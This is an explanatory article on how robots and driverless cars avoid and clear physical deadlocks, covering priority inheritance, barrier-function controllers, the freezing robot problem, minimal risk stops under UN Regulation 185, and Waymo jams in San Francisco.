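1. **Is the jam real?** A timeout is enough to justify a small concession, but a large one needs a second check that brings new evidence.
2. **Is the concession permitted?** The agent checks its limits on delay, money and partial results, and any acts that its principal has forbidden.
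3. **Is it safe?** The agent compares the risk of backing off with the risk of staying, including the risk to people who are not part of the jam.
4. **Is it reversible?** If so, the agent can try it and return if it fails. If not, the agent needs stronger evidence that the jam is real and that nothing smaller will work.
5. **Will it clear the jam?** The concession must release what the other party needs, and the other party must be able to use it, which a broken-down robot is not.
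6. **If any answer is no, who can help?** The principal can give permission, the building's operator can move a broken robot, and the other party may be able to explain what it is waiting for. The agent should set a time limit for the answer and meanwhile make any smaller concession that passes the other checks.

Suppose the robot carrying blood samples meets another company's robot, which asks it to leave the samples at an unattended desk and reverse out. The blood robot backs up half a metre and the other robot follows, so the jam is probably real. The blood robot's instructions allow it to reverse but not to leave samples unattended. A nurse is standing behind it, so it sounds a warning and waits until the nurse moves. It then backs into a passing bay with the samples on board, lets the other robot through and continues its delivery. Its log records a delay of 40 seconds and the request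 it refused.

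## How robots clear a physical jam

A robot that has decided to give way still has to find a movement that lets the other robot through. Many robots follow rules that prevent collisions but can leave two robots motionless on either side of a doorway.

### Why careful robots still jam

A common way for robots to avoid collisions is to rule out the velocities that would cause one. Robot A excludes any velocity that would make it hit robot B if B kept its present speed and direction, then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one it prefers. In Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a widely used rule of this kind, each robot makes part of the correction and relies on the other to make the rest. On an open floor, two robots that meet head-on each veer a little and pass.

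Robots have no room to veer at a doorway. Suppose A and B approach a door from the same side at the same moment, A from the left and B from the right, and only one fits through at a time. Steering away from each other would take them toward the door frame, so both slow down instead. Their positions are still mirror images, so the rule makes both slow down again at each step until they stop beside the opening.

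The survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that robots using reactive rules like ORCA can stall when they meet symmetrically, unless something breaks the symmetry or sets a priority. People rarely have this trouble. When two people reach a door together, one slows just enough to let the other go first, while staying close to a normal walking pace.

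### What counts as a social mini-game

The survey calls these encounters "social mini-games". Each robot has a set of preferred paths, the ones it would take if it were alone, such as the shortest. A social mini-game occurs when, for at least one pair of robots, every combination of their preferred paths would make their bodies overlap for longer than some minimum time. At least one robot then has to accept a worse path or speed than it would choose alone. If one of the robots has another preferred path that avoids the clash, the encounter doesn't count, because that robot can switch without losing anything.

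Social mini-games typically occur at doorways, hallways, crossings and blind corners. Most involve two to four robots, though a large building can contain several games at once. Chandra and colleagues measure an encounter's symmetry by comparing the line between two robots with the direction of their relative motion. When the line and the direction match, each robot sees the other at a constant bearing while the distance shrinks, so they are heading for the same spot at the same time.

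The survey compares three methods in simulations with two robots. IMPC-DR repeatedly plans a short stretch of path ahead and has a built-in way to resolve deadlocks. CADRL is a policy that robots learn by trial and error. ORCA-MAPF follows ORCA until robots get stuck, then plans their paths jointly. Both robots reached their goals in every run with all three methods, so the test doesn't show which method is least likely to jam, but the robots gave way differently under each one.

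| Place | Method | Average change in speed | Departure from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | ORCA-MAPF | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| | IMPC-DR | 1.96 | 0.09 |
| | CADRL | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Hallway | ORCA-MAPF | 1.61 | 0.46 |
| | IMPC-DR | 1.90 | 0.03 |
| | CADRL | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Crossing | ORCA-MAPF | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| | IMPC-DR | 2.80 | 0.18 |
| | CADRL | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Robots using CADRL kept a steady speed and gave way by making detours, while those using IMPC-DR stayed close to their paths and gave up time instead, braking and accelerating hard. A detour needs free floor space, so giving up time is more useful in a tight corridor.

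These figures do not fit well with the survey's own labels. Chandra and colleagues call a method minimally invasive if it doesn't change a robot's heading and changes its speed as little as possible. They class ORCA-MAPF as minimally invasive and IMPC-DR as invasive, yet robots using IMPC-DR stayed closer to the ideal path in both the doorway and the hallway. IMPC-DR also moved robots through the doorway at about fifty times the rate of ORCA-MAPF. Both methods finished every run, so a gap that large may partly reflect different scales or speeds in the simulations.

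### Lending priority to the robot in the way

Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT) clears jams by making the robot in front act on behalf of the robot behind it. It divides the floor into cells that hold one robot each, and time into steps. At every step, each robot has a different priority, and the robots choose their next cells in order, highest priority first. If a robot wants a cell that another robot occupies, the occupant inherits its priority and must then find somewhere to go or report that it can't.

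Suppose four robots stand on a small floor with five cells:

| Cell 1: robot A | Cell 2: robot B | Cell 3: robot C |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4: empty | Cell 5: robot D | Wall |

Robots move up, down or sideways but not diagonally. A has the highest priority and wants to move into cell 2.

1. A claims cell 2. B is standing there, so A lends B its priority and waits for an answer.
2. B has to leave. It would prefer cell 3, where C is standing, so B passes the priority on to C.
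3. C's only way out is cell 2, which A has already claimed. C reports failure to B and will stay where it is.
4. B tries cell 5 instead and lends the priority to D.
5. D can move into cell 4, which is empty. It reports success to B, and B reports success to A.
6. D, B and A all move together, D into cell 4, B into cell 5 and A into cell 2.

Lending priority matters when other robots are competing for space. Suppose a fifth robot, E, ranks below A but above D and also wants cell 4. With only its own priority, D would lose cell 4 to E and have nowhere to go, so A would be stuck behind lower-ranked robots. Because D has A's priority, it gets cell 4 and E has to choose again.

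The reports of failure matter just as much, because a robot that has to make way may have nowhere to go. PIBT checks for this before any robot moves. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2020) describes the process as a tree search. The robot with the highest priority is the root, and each loan of priority adds a branch. Each failure sends the search back to the last robot with another option, and the search ends when it finds a cell that a robot can move into.

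### When the guarantee holds

In the example, A was guaranteed to get cell 2 because cells 1, 2, 5 and 4 form a loop. If cell 4 had also held a robot, D could have pushed that robot into cell 1, which A was leaving, and all four robots would have moved one place round the loop. The same argument works for any loop of at least three cells, however crowded.

*winPIBT* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2019) states the resulting guarantee. If every pair of neighbouring cells lies on such a loop, every robot reaches its destination within a number of steps equal to the number of robots times the map's diameter. The diameter is the length of the shortest route between the two cells farthest apart. A 10-by-10 grid has a diameter of 18, so 20 robots would each arrive within 360 steps.

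The robot with the highest priority can always take the next step on its shortest route, so it arrives within 18 steps. Its priority then drops, and another robot has the highest. Since priority grows with time, as in ageing, each robot that has not yet arrived eventually has the highest priority. The limit comes from the worst case, in which robots arrive one after another, and most would arrive much sooner.

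The guarantee does not ensure that all the robots will be at their destinations at the same time, because a robot that has arrived may have to move off again to let another through. This is acceptable in a warehouse, where a robot that has dropped off its load gets a new job, but not for a fleet that has to park in assigned bays at the end of the day.

A dead end breaks the condition. In the example, cell 3 is an alcove that opens only onto cell 2. Suppose every robot except A and C has left, A is in cell 2 and wants to enter the alcove, and C is in the alcove and wants to leave. If A has the higher priority, it claims cell 3 and lends C its priority, and C reports failure. A's next-best choice is to stay in cell 2, one step from its destination, so C can't leave. Both priorities rise by the same amount at each step, so A keeps the higher priority and the robots repeat the exchange forever,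 even though three of the five cells are empty.

The loop condition is sufficient but not necessary. A single corridor between two large rooms isn't on a loop, but a high-priority robot can still push another back out of it as long as the room behind has space. If that room is full, the robots may jam. A building's designer can sometimes solve a problem that the robots' programmer can't, in this case by adding a second corridor between the rooms, which would create a loop and restore the guarantee.

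### Dead ends, delays and turns

Warehouses have many dead ends because shelves and loading bays often stand at the end of a lane. In *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance*, Fujitani, Yamauchi and colleagues (2022) fix the alcove problem by giving temporary priority to any robot that is in a dead end and has a destination outside it. That robot outranks every robot that isn't in the same position. C would outrank A, and A would have to back into cell 1 or cell 5 to let C out.

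Their guarantee requires that the dead ends branch off a main area where the loop condition holds, and that the main area have more cells than there are robots. No delivery can begin and end in the same dead-end area, and a robot may enter a dead-end area only if its destination is there. In a second version, robots can wait in side branches while others pass. Fujitani and colleagues compared both versions with token passing, in which robots take turns planning their routes around the other robots' routes, which are kept in a shared record. Their versions were more efficient in most tests.

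PIBT also looks only one step ahead. When two robots have to swap places, the one with the lower priority may keep stepping back in front of the other instead of moving aside once. In *winPIBT*, a robot reserves several steps at a time. Okumura and colleagues found that this reduced livelock and usually gave shorter routes, as long as the number of steps suited the map.

The basic method assumes that all robots move at the same instant, which real robots rarely do. Causal-PIBT, a 2020 version by Okumura and colleagues, needs no common clock. A robot requests a cell, moves once that cell is empty, and counts as occupying both cells until the move is complete. A full loop of robots can no longer rotate, because each must wait for the one ahead to leave, so the search has to find an empty cell. But a slow robot delays only those waiting for its cell, and every robot still reaches its destination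 in finite time.

Turning causes a similar problem. Many warehouse robots have to rotate on the spot before they can drive in a new direction. Suppose D in the example faces away from cell 4. It can correctly report that it is able to move there, but it spends the next step turning and is still in cell 5 when B is due to enter. In *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026), the robots agree on cells as before, and a separate procedure then decides whether each robot should turn, drive or wait.

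Tao and Yu published a simpler version in 2025, but its robots could still get stuck, either blocking one another or repeatedly pushing others away from destinations they had already reached. The 2026 method adds a detector that finds pairs of robots that need to swap places and makes one of them yield. It also adds a trigger that uses the record of recent pushes to stop robots from shoving each other back and forth. The method planned routes for up to 1,000 robots within seconds, and Tao and colleagues also ran it on real TurtleBot4 robots.

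Real-Time LaCAM (2025) uses PIBT within a larger search. Its planner keeps searching over arrangements of the whole fleet while the robots drive, and PIBT proposes the next arrangement. Unlike PIBT alone, this method is guaranteed to eventually find a solution if one exists. According to Tao and colleagues, *Anytime PIBT* (2025) found that improving the choices at each step does not necessarily improve the routes by a similar amount.

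### Barriers that keep robots safe and stop them short

PIBT treats a robot as a token that moves from cell to cell. Engineers who have to control speed and braking often use control barrier functions instead. A barrier function assigns each situation a number *h*, which is positive when the robots are safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller limits how quickly *h* may fall, commonly by requiring that its rate of change never be less than −*γh*, where *γ* is a constant the designer chooses.

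Suppose *h* is the gap between two robots minus the 1 metre they must keep, and *γ* is 0.5 per second. When the gap is 5 metres, *h* is 4 metres and the gap may shrink by up to 2 metres per second. At 2 metres it may shrink by only half a metre per second, and at 1 metre it may not shrink at all. Many times a second, the controller chooses a command that satisfies this limit and is as close as possible to the one the robot would otherwise follow. If the robots can brake hard enough to stay within the limit, the gap never falls below 1 metre.

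The limit keeps robots safe but doesn't ensure that they reach their goals, a property called liveness. Two robots that drive towards each other along a corridor will slow down smoothly and stop 1 metre apart. The limit rules out each robot's command to go forward, so the controller chooses the closest permitted command, which is to stand still. If the robots face each other exactly, they will stop even on an open floor, because moving sideways would be further from the forward command than standing still.

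How long a deadlock lasts depends on whether it is stable. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) cites an analysis of two robots in which the deadlock is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge, so a slight misalignment is enough for the robots to slide past each other. In other designs, the robots settle back into the deadlock after a small disturbance. According to *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026), this happens when each robot acts only on what it senses nearby and has no model of the others.

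### Tipping the balance

One remedy is a right-hand rule, under which a stalled robot moves to its right. Two robots that face each other then move to opposite sides of the floor and pass. The rule also helps at the doorway, where the robot on the left moves towards the opening and the robot on the right moves away from it. The robots don't need to exchange messages, but they must all follow the same rule. If one maker's robots moved left instead, one of them would step to the same side as a right-moving robot facing it, like the people in Oracle's corridor example.

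The rule doesn't help in a corridor one robot wide, where robots have no room to move right. Chandra and colleagues list it among the invasive methods, because a fixed order can force a fast robot with a low rank to slow down suddenly.

Another remedy is to disturb the standstill by adding a small push to one robot's command. If the standstill is unstable, any push will do. If it is stable, the push must be strong or long enough to move the robots out of the region from which they would return to it. The pushes must also differ between robots, which a coin toss like Lehmann and Rabin's can ensure. Changing a robot's speed is gentler than changing its direction, because the robot can stay on its path.

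Sinhmar and colleagues go further and design the controller so that indecision is unstable whenever a collision threatens. Each robot keeps to its planned path but adjusts its speed according to an internal value *z*, driving faster than usual when *z* is positive and slower when it is negative. It estimates when it and each neighbour will enter and leave the stretch where their paths come too close. If those times overlap, the controller pushes *z* slightly towards positive for the robot due to arrive first and towards negative for the other.

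The robots' movements then reinforce these pushes. Suppose two robots approach a right-angled crossing at 1 metre per second and must stay 1 metre apart. Each has a contested stretch 2 metres long, which starts 5 metres ahead of A and 5.1 metres ahead of B. At their current speeds, A would be inside its stretch from 5.0 to 7.0 seconds from now and B from 5.1 to 7.1. A speeds up a little and B slows down a little, which widens A's lead and strengthens both pushes. The conflict is over by the time A is driving 20% faster and B 13% slower. If they had made those changes immediately, A would have left its stretch after 5.83 seconds and B would have entered its own after 5.86.

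Without a conflict, *z* fades back to zero and the robots return to their normal speeds. In simplified form, *z* fades at a rate *ρ*, and the speed change it causes feeds back into *z* with strength *k*. Small differences die out if *k* is less than *ρ*, but if *k* is greater, they grow until one robot clearly leads. The controller raises *k* as a collision gets closer, so the robots ignore distant conflicts but cannot stay undecided about urgent ones. Slight differences in distance, motors or measurements are enough to determine which robot leads, so the robots don't need a random number generator.

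Sinhmar and colleagues proved that groups of any size pass safely and in finite time under this controller, without messages or priorities set beforehand. The proof requires every robot to run the controller, to sense others early enough, and to be able to resolve the conflict by changing speed alone. It therefore excludes head-on meetings. The contested stretch extends on each side of the crossing point by the required distance divided by the sine of the angle between the paths:

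| Angle between the paths | Contested stretch on each side, for 1 metre of clearance |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1 metre |
| 30° | 2 metres |
| 10° | 5.8 metres |
| Close to 0° | No limit |

Robots that meet at a shallow angle have to detect each other much earlier. The controller can handle doorways and crossings that robots approach at an angle, but not head-on meetings in a corridor. No choice of speeds lets both robots through there, so a path planner has to send one of them another way or back it out.

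### Writing down who should yield

In Rostomyan and colleagues' method, the designer sets how strongly each robot should go ahead of each other robot, rather than letting small differences decide the order. These numbers form a "yielding matrix". One controller collects every robot's position and speed and calculates all their accelerations together, so control is centralized, unlike in Sinhmar and colleagues' method.

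At each moment, the controller weighs two costs. One rises when a robot departs from the acceleration it would choose alone. The other depends on pairs of robots. Suppose A's preference number over B is *q*ᴀ, B's over A is *q*ʙ, and the hardest braking either can do is −3.4 metres per second squared. One part of the pair's cost is

−3.4 × (*q*ᴀ − *q*ʙ) × (A's acceleration − B's acceleration).

If *q*ᴀ is 2 and *q*ʙ is 1, this part falls by 3.4 for every unit by which A accelerates harder than B, so the controller tends to send A ahead. Because this preference is a penalty rather than a strict rule, the controller can still send B first if circumstances demand it. The barrier function separately ensures that at most one robot at a time is in the danger zone around the crossing point.

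The proof that the robots can't deadlock requires one robot to outrank every other, and each robot's ordinary controller to command forward motion whenever that robot has stopped. If all the robots had stopped before the crossing, the barrier would place no limit on acceleration, because their speed would be zero. The top-ranked robot's controller would command it to start, and the preferences would also favor forward motion, so it would move off. The proof doesn't cover a ring of preferences, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, because no robot outranks all the others.

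Rostomyan and colleagues tested the design in simulations with two robots that started at rest, each 30 metres from the crossing point, and aimed for 3 metres per second. Swapping the preferences reversed the crossing order. When the controller gave 90% of the weight to the robots' own preferred accelerations, both sped up, then one slowed near the crossing. With a weight of only 10%, the yielding robot hung back from the start and took longer to get through. Each calculation took 1.4 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

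In the failure test, A had the higher preference but braked to a halt when it was 10 metres from the crossing point, as if it had detected an obstacle. B had been yielding, but then crossed first. A strict rule that A always goes first would have kept B waiting even though A had stopped. At 3 metres per second, A needs only about 1.3 metres to brake, so it would have stopped well outside the danger zone, which has a radius of 4 metres once a robot has stopped.

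But if A fails inside the danger zone, B stops at the edge. This prevents a collision, but both robots stay where they are until somebody moves A. The preferences can't clear the jam because they only affect who goes first, and A is blocking the only route.

These tests give the design modest support. They cover two robots in simulation, and each robot keeps to its own straight corridor, so the design handles crossings but not head-on meetings in the same corridor. Because the robots have limited braking, they sometimes cannot satisfy the barrier's limit exactly. Rostomyan and colleagues compensate by widening the zone until even the worst shortfall leaves enough room, which makes the safety margins larger than the robots strictly need.

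### Calling in a planner for the stuck group

A central planner can clear jams that local rules can't, because it can send several robots backwards in the right order. But planning gets much harder as the fleet grows. A robot on a grid can move in four directions or wait, so it has up to 5 choices at each step. Three robots have up to 125 joint choices, and ten have nearly 10 million, though planners have ways to avoid checking them all.

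Hybrid methods use the planner only where it is needed. The robots drive with a cheap local rule until they detect a jam, and then work through four steps:

1. They identify which robots are stuck and draw a boundary around them.
2. They convert the floor inside the boundary into a grid of cells.
3. A planner finds moves that take each stuck robot past the others, and the robots follow them.
4. Once they are clear, the robots go back to the local rule.

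ORCA-MAPF, by Dergachev and Yakovlev, is one such method. In some of their tests, adding the planner raised the share of successful runs from 15% to 99%. These were the most favourable cases, in tight spaces where ORCA alone usually got stuck, so the gain would be much smaller in a building with wide corridors. The result shows that most of those failures came from a lack of coordination, because the robots and the floor were the same with and without the planner.

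The *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework* does the same for robots with learned driving policies. Its alarm goes off when robots slow down together without making progress. Its theorem guarantees that the stuck group will get free if the group's problem has a solution and the grid has at least two free cells.

One free cell may not be enough to clear a jam. Suppose a junction has west, north and east cells that each open only onto a middle cell. Robot A is in the west cell, robot B is in the east cell, and they need to swap places. If the north and middle cells are free, A drives through the middle into the north cell, B crosses to the west, and A comes back out and goes east. If a third robot occupies the north cell, only the middle cell is free, and any robot that enters it can only go back to the cell it left, so A and B cannot swap.

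The theorem also requires that a solution exist, because two free cells don't guarantee one. Two robots in a long corridor with both ends closed can never swap places, no matter how many empty cells are between them. For a small group, the planner can quickly report that no solution exists, and extending the boundary to include a side room may make the problem easy to solve.

The planner can only predict the movements of robots that follow its plan. A nurse who walks into the grid, or a robot from another company, may take one of the free cells while the robots are moving. The group then has to stop and plan again.

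### Choosing among the methods

The survey divides methods into those that prevent deadlocks and those that resolve them. Prevention keeps robots from stopping, but it depends on predicting what others will do, and a wrong prediction leads to needless detours. Methods that act only after a jam forms make fewer such mistakes but can struggle when many jams happen at once. The methods also differ in what robots have to share and what they gain by sharing it.

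| Method | Communication needed | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA alone | None, only sensing | None against stalling | Jams in tight, symmetric places |
| Right-hand rule | None, but all must use the same hand | None where there is no room to pass | Detours and sudden braking |
| PIBT | Messages between robots up to two cells apart, and moves in step | Every robot arrives, if all neighbouring cells lie on loops | Extra steps for robots with low priority |
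| Sinhmar and colleagues' controller | None, only sensing | Safe passage in finite time, except head-on | Long sensing range and careful tuning |
| Rostomyan and colleagues' controller | Every robot's position and speed, sent to one computer | No standstill before a crossing, if one robot outranks the rest | Wide safety margins and reliance on one computer |
| Hybrid with a planner | Positions and goals of the stuck group | The group gets free, if a solution and two free cells exist | Planning that gets much harder as the group grows |

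For a single company's fleet in a warehouse with loops, PIBT is a strong choice. It needs little computing, and its guarantee covers crowded floors. In a building with many narrow dead ends, the temporary priorities or a hybrid planner would be safer. Robots that can't exchange messages can still manage crossings by adjusting their speeds, but they need another method for corridors, even if it is only a rule that the robot nearer its own end backs out.

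These guarantees don't cover robots that don't take part. PIBT works only if the robot in front accepts the priority lent to it, and Sinhmar and colleagues' proof assumes that every robot adjusts its speed in the same way. In a hospital where several companies' robots share the corridors, the owner could make supporting one common method a condition of entry. Without such a requirement, a robot that meets one that may not share its method has to fall back on small test movements, coin tosses and a call for help.

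## When a safe stop becomes the blockage

A robot that cannot coordinate with the one in front of it may have to call for help and stand still until an answer comes. Many machines that work near people have a safe stop, which means that by default they halt and wait when they are unsure or faulty. This protects the people nearby, but a machine that halts in a corridor or a traffic lane can block everybody behind it. Driverless taxis have blocked streets in San Francisco in this way, most seriously during a power cut in December 2025 and after a fireworks display in July 2026.

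### Why machines stop when they are unsure

Stopping requires very little knowledge. A robot whose camera has failed can't tell whether the passing bay behind it is empty, but it can still cut its motor. The energy a vehicle brings to a collision rises with the square of its speed, so slowing from 10 metres per second to 5 removes three-quarters of it, and stopping removes the rest. Stopping also gives a person time to look at the problem.

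Moving again after a stop can do far more harm than blocking a lane. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

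Stopping in traffic has its own dangers, though. The paper cites an analysis in which 58% of the driverless-car crashes that companies reported to California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many of the cars had braked without good reason. But federal regulators investigated Cruise for hard braking, and the company recalled its software to correct the problem.

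A car that stops without hurting anyone still hasn't given way if it blocks road that others need. Other people can also trigger the stop. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, a more deliberate way of exploiting cautious cars than stepping out in front of them.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop when nothing is wrong with it. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe". The robot then stays where it is or makes unnecessary evasive moves.

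Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, one 1 metre from the left wall and the other 1 metre from the right. The robot isn't sure where they will go, so it keeps clear of a zone around each person that widens by half a metre on each side for every second the robot looks ahead. Two seconds ahead, each zone is 2 metres wide, and together they cover the whole corridor. The robot finds no safe path and stops, although the two people would probably have let it through.

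*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a robot that predicts each person's path perfectly can still freeze if it has no model of how people and robots cooperate. Two friends walking side by side may take up the whole width of an empty corridor, but they will usually make room for somebody coming the other way.

Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict its own path and everyone else's together. Suppose a robot and a person approach a narrow doorway. If the robot weren't there, the person would keep to the middle 80% of the time and to one side 20%. The robot can get through only if the person keeps to the side. It weights going through at 90% and stopping at 10%. The table shows how likely each combination is before and after the robot rules out collisions.

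| Robot | Person | Predicted separately | Predicted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through | Keeps to the middle | 72% | 0% |
| Goes through | Moves aside | 18% | 64% |
| Stops | Keeps to the middle | 8% | 29% |
| Stops | Moves aside | 2% | 7% |

A robot that predicts the person's movement separately from its own calculates an 80% chance of a collision if it goes through, so it stops. A robot that predicts both movements together rules out the combinations that end in a collision and chooses the most likely one left, in which it goes through and the person moves aside. The actual method predicts whole paths and gives near-collisions a very low probability instead of ruling them out. The robot takes one step, observes what everybody did and predicts again, so it can still stop if the person doesn't move.

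*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) compared ways of planning a robot's path through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor among people who had not rehearsed, and it completed 488 runs in about three months. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. A simpler planner, which only reacted to things nearby, failed once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. At densities near 1 person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control.

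This is good evidence that expecting cooperation helps, but the robot had some advantages. An operator walked within a few metres of it on every run, which probably affected how people behaved. People also have to see a robot before they can make room for it, and they barely noticed this one's original body in a crowd, so the researchers gave it a bulkier torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

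Caution can slow a robot long before it freezes. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite work in which a robot's performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although the robot did not freeze until 0.55. They attribute this to robots treating a person's willingness to make room as fixed. A person crossing an open hall may wander widely, but will keep to one side of a doorway if a robot is coming through. They support this explanation with a single worked example, which illustrates the cause but does not establish how common it is.

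A robot can also avoid the problem without anyone's cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians are likely to hem the robot in, marks out the area where it could freeze, and steers it around that area in advance. The method suits moderately dense crowds, with up to about 1 person per square metre. It needs room for a detour, which corridors often lack.

### Where a car may end its trip

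When a driverless car can't finish a trip, it has to stop somewhere. The state it should reach is usually called the minimal risk condition, which the ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car may need to reach this condition because a part has failed, because it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, or because a human driver has not taken over when asked.

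The standard divides stops into those in a traffic lane and those on the road shoulder:

| Type of stop | What the car does | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes without steering to follow the lane | Its own lane, and perhaps part of another on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brakes while steering to stay in its lane | Its own lane |
| Shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lane and stops beside it | The shoulder, which emergency vehicles may need |

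The car should stop in the safest way it can, which may not be the quickest. It may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. The 2024 document sets detailed requirements only for the two simplest types of stop, straight stops and in-lane stops, and both leave the car in traffic.

Under the standard, a car that has begun this kind of stop cannot return to normal driving on its own. A temporary halt doesn't count if the car can still drive. A taxi that pauses at a dark traffic light to ask for advice may therefore never enter a minimal risk condition, even if it blocks a bus for ten minutes.

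### UN Regulation 185 and the in-lane stop

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries that belong to the underlying treaty. It takes effect six months after that notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

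The UNECE regulation requires a driverless system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition", which avoids implying that the car has reached the lowest possible risk.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposed guidance on a regulation for automated driving. The regulation sets out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the final state should be. The guidance expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Its examples of acceptable end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the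 shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

In April 2026, SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, asked for changes to related texts. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes requiring a car that leaves its intended operating conditions to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal about what manufacturers must report, notes that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, and that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches a mitigated risk condition in such a place. A regulator relying on those reports could therefore miss a car that stops correctly across a tram line.

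Another paragraph of the regulation, on unreasonable disruption of traffic, might apply to some of these stops. Delegates were still revising the guidance on it in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The argument for a minimum standard

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that an in-lane stop should count as a minimal risk condition only when the car could not reasonably have done better. An essay by Smith for Stanford CIS, Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, distinguishes between two conditions:

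- The attainable condition is the safest state the car can reach with whatever is still working, including its driving system.
- The expected condition is the safest state that a properly working driving system could reach, given the state of the rest of the car and the road.

Suppose a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driving system could get it to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best the system can do and all that is expected of it. The same is true if a blizzard makes the road impassable. If a collision with a deer instead destroys the car's sensors, the car can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

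Smith therefore proposes a minimum requirement that a car ending its trip early should stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or a fault in the rest of the car prevents it. Without this requirement, the definition of the minimal risk condition is circular. If the condition is whatever state a particular system can reach, every system reaches it, and a car that can only brake in its lane meets the standard as well as one that can find a parking space.

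The floor also affects how companies may describe their cars. At level 3 of SAE's scale, a human must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. By Smith's standard, a system that regularly stops in traffic when it needs help belongs at level 3.

One objection, which Smith acknowledges, is that engineers can't always separate the driving system from the rest of the car. A part that moves the brakes, for example, could belong to either. Under the floor, the car hit by the deer should still stop in its lane rather than creep blindly towards the shoulder. The stop would count as a failure, which gives the manufacturer a reason to fit backup sensors. That makes the proposal stronger than the UN guidance, which accepts an in-lane stop regardless of why the car couldn't do better.

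### Three jams in San Francisco

On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco in what residents called a standoff. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video in which two of the cars appear to have hit each other, and a third coming the other way seems to have stopped when it detected them. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes Waymo as saying that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The cars were empty. A Waymo worker came to the scene, but residents could not drive out in the meantime.

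The reports suggest that the third car was waiting for the other two, which had stopped after touching. Nothing indicates that those two were waiting for the third, so the cars were probably not deadlocked, although they looked it. A wait-for graph would have arrows from the third car to the other two but none back. A rule about who goes first would have helped only if the cars could drive on after the contact.

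Two weeks later, on 20 December, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

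According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so there were roughly 1.6 long stops per car. The figures do not show how many of those stops happened at dark signals, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate.

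Some of the cars were also blocking one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that freeing one car may require freeing another first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. Suppose a remote worker tells car A to go, but car B is stopped in front of it and still waiting for help. Car A can't move until B gets an answer too. Cars that block one another all the way around a city block form a true ring, but a queue of requests for help can hold up traffic even without one.

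Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that the cars had blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The Assembly's paper says the cars eventually finished their trips and returned, but tow-truck operators told Axios they spent hours towing Waymo cars.

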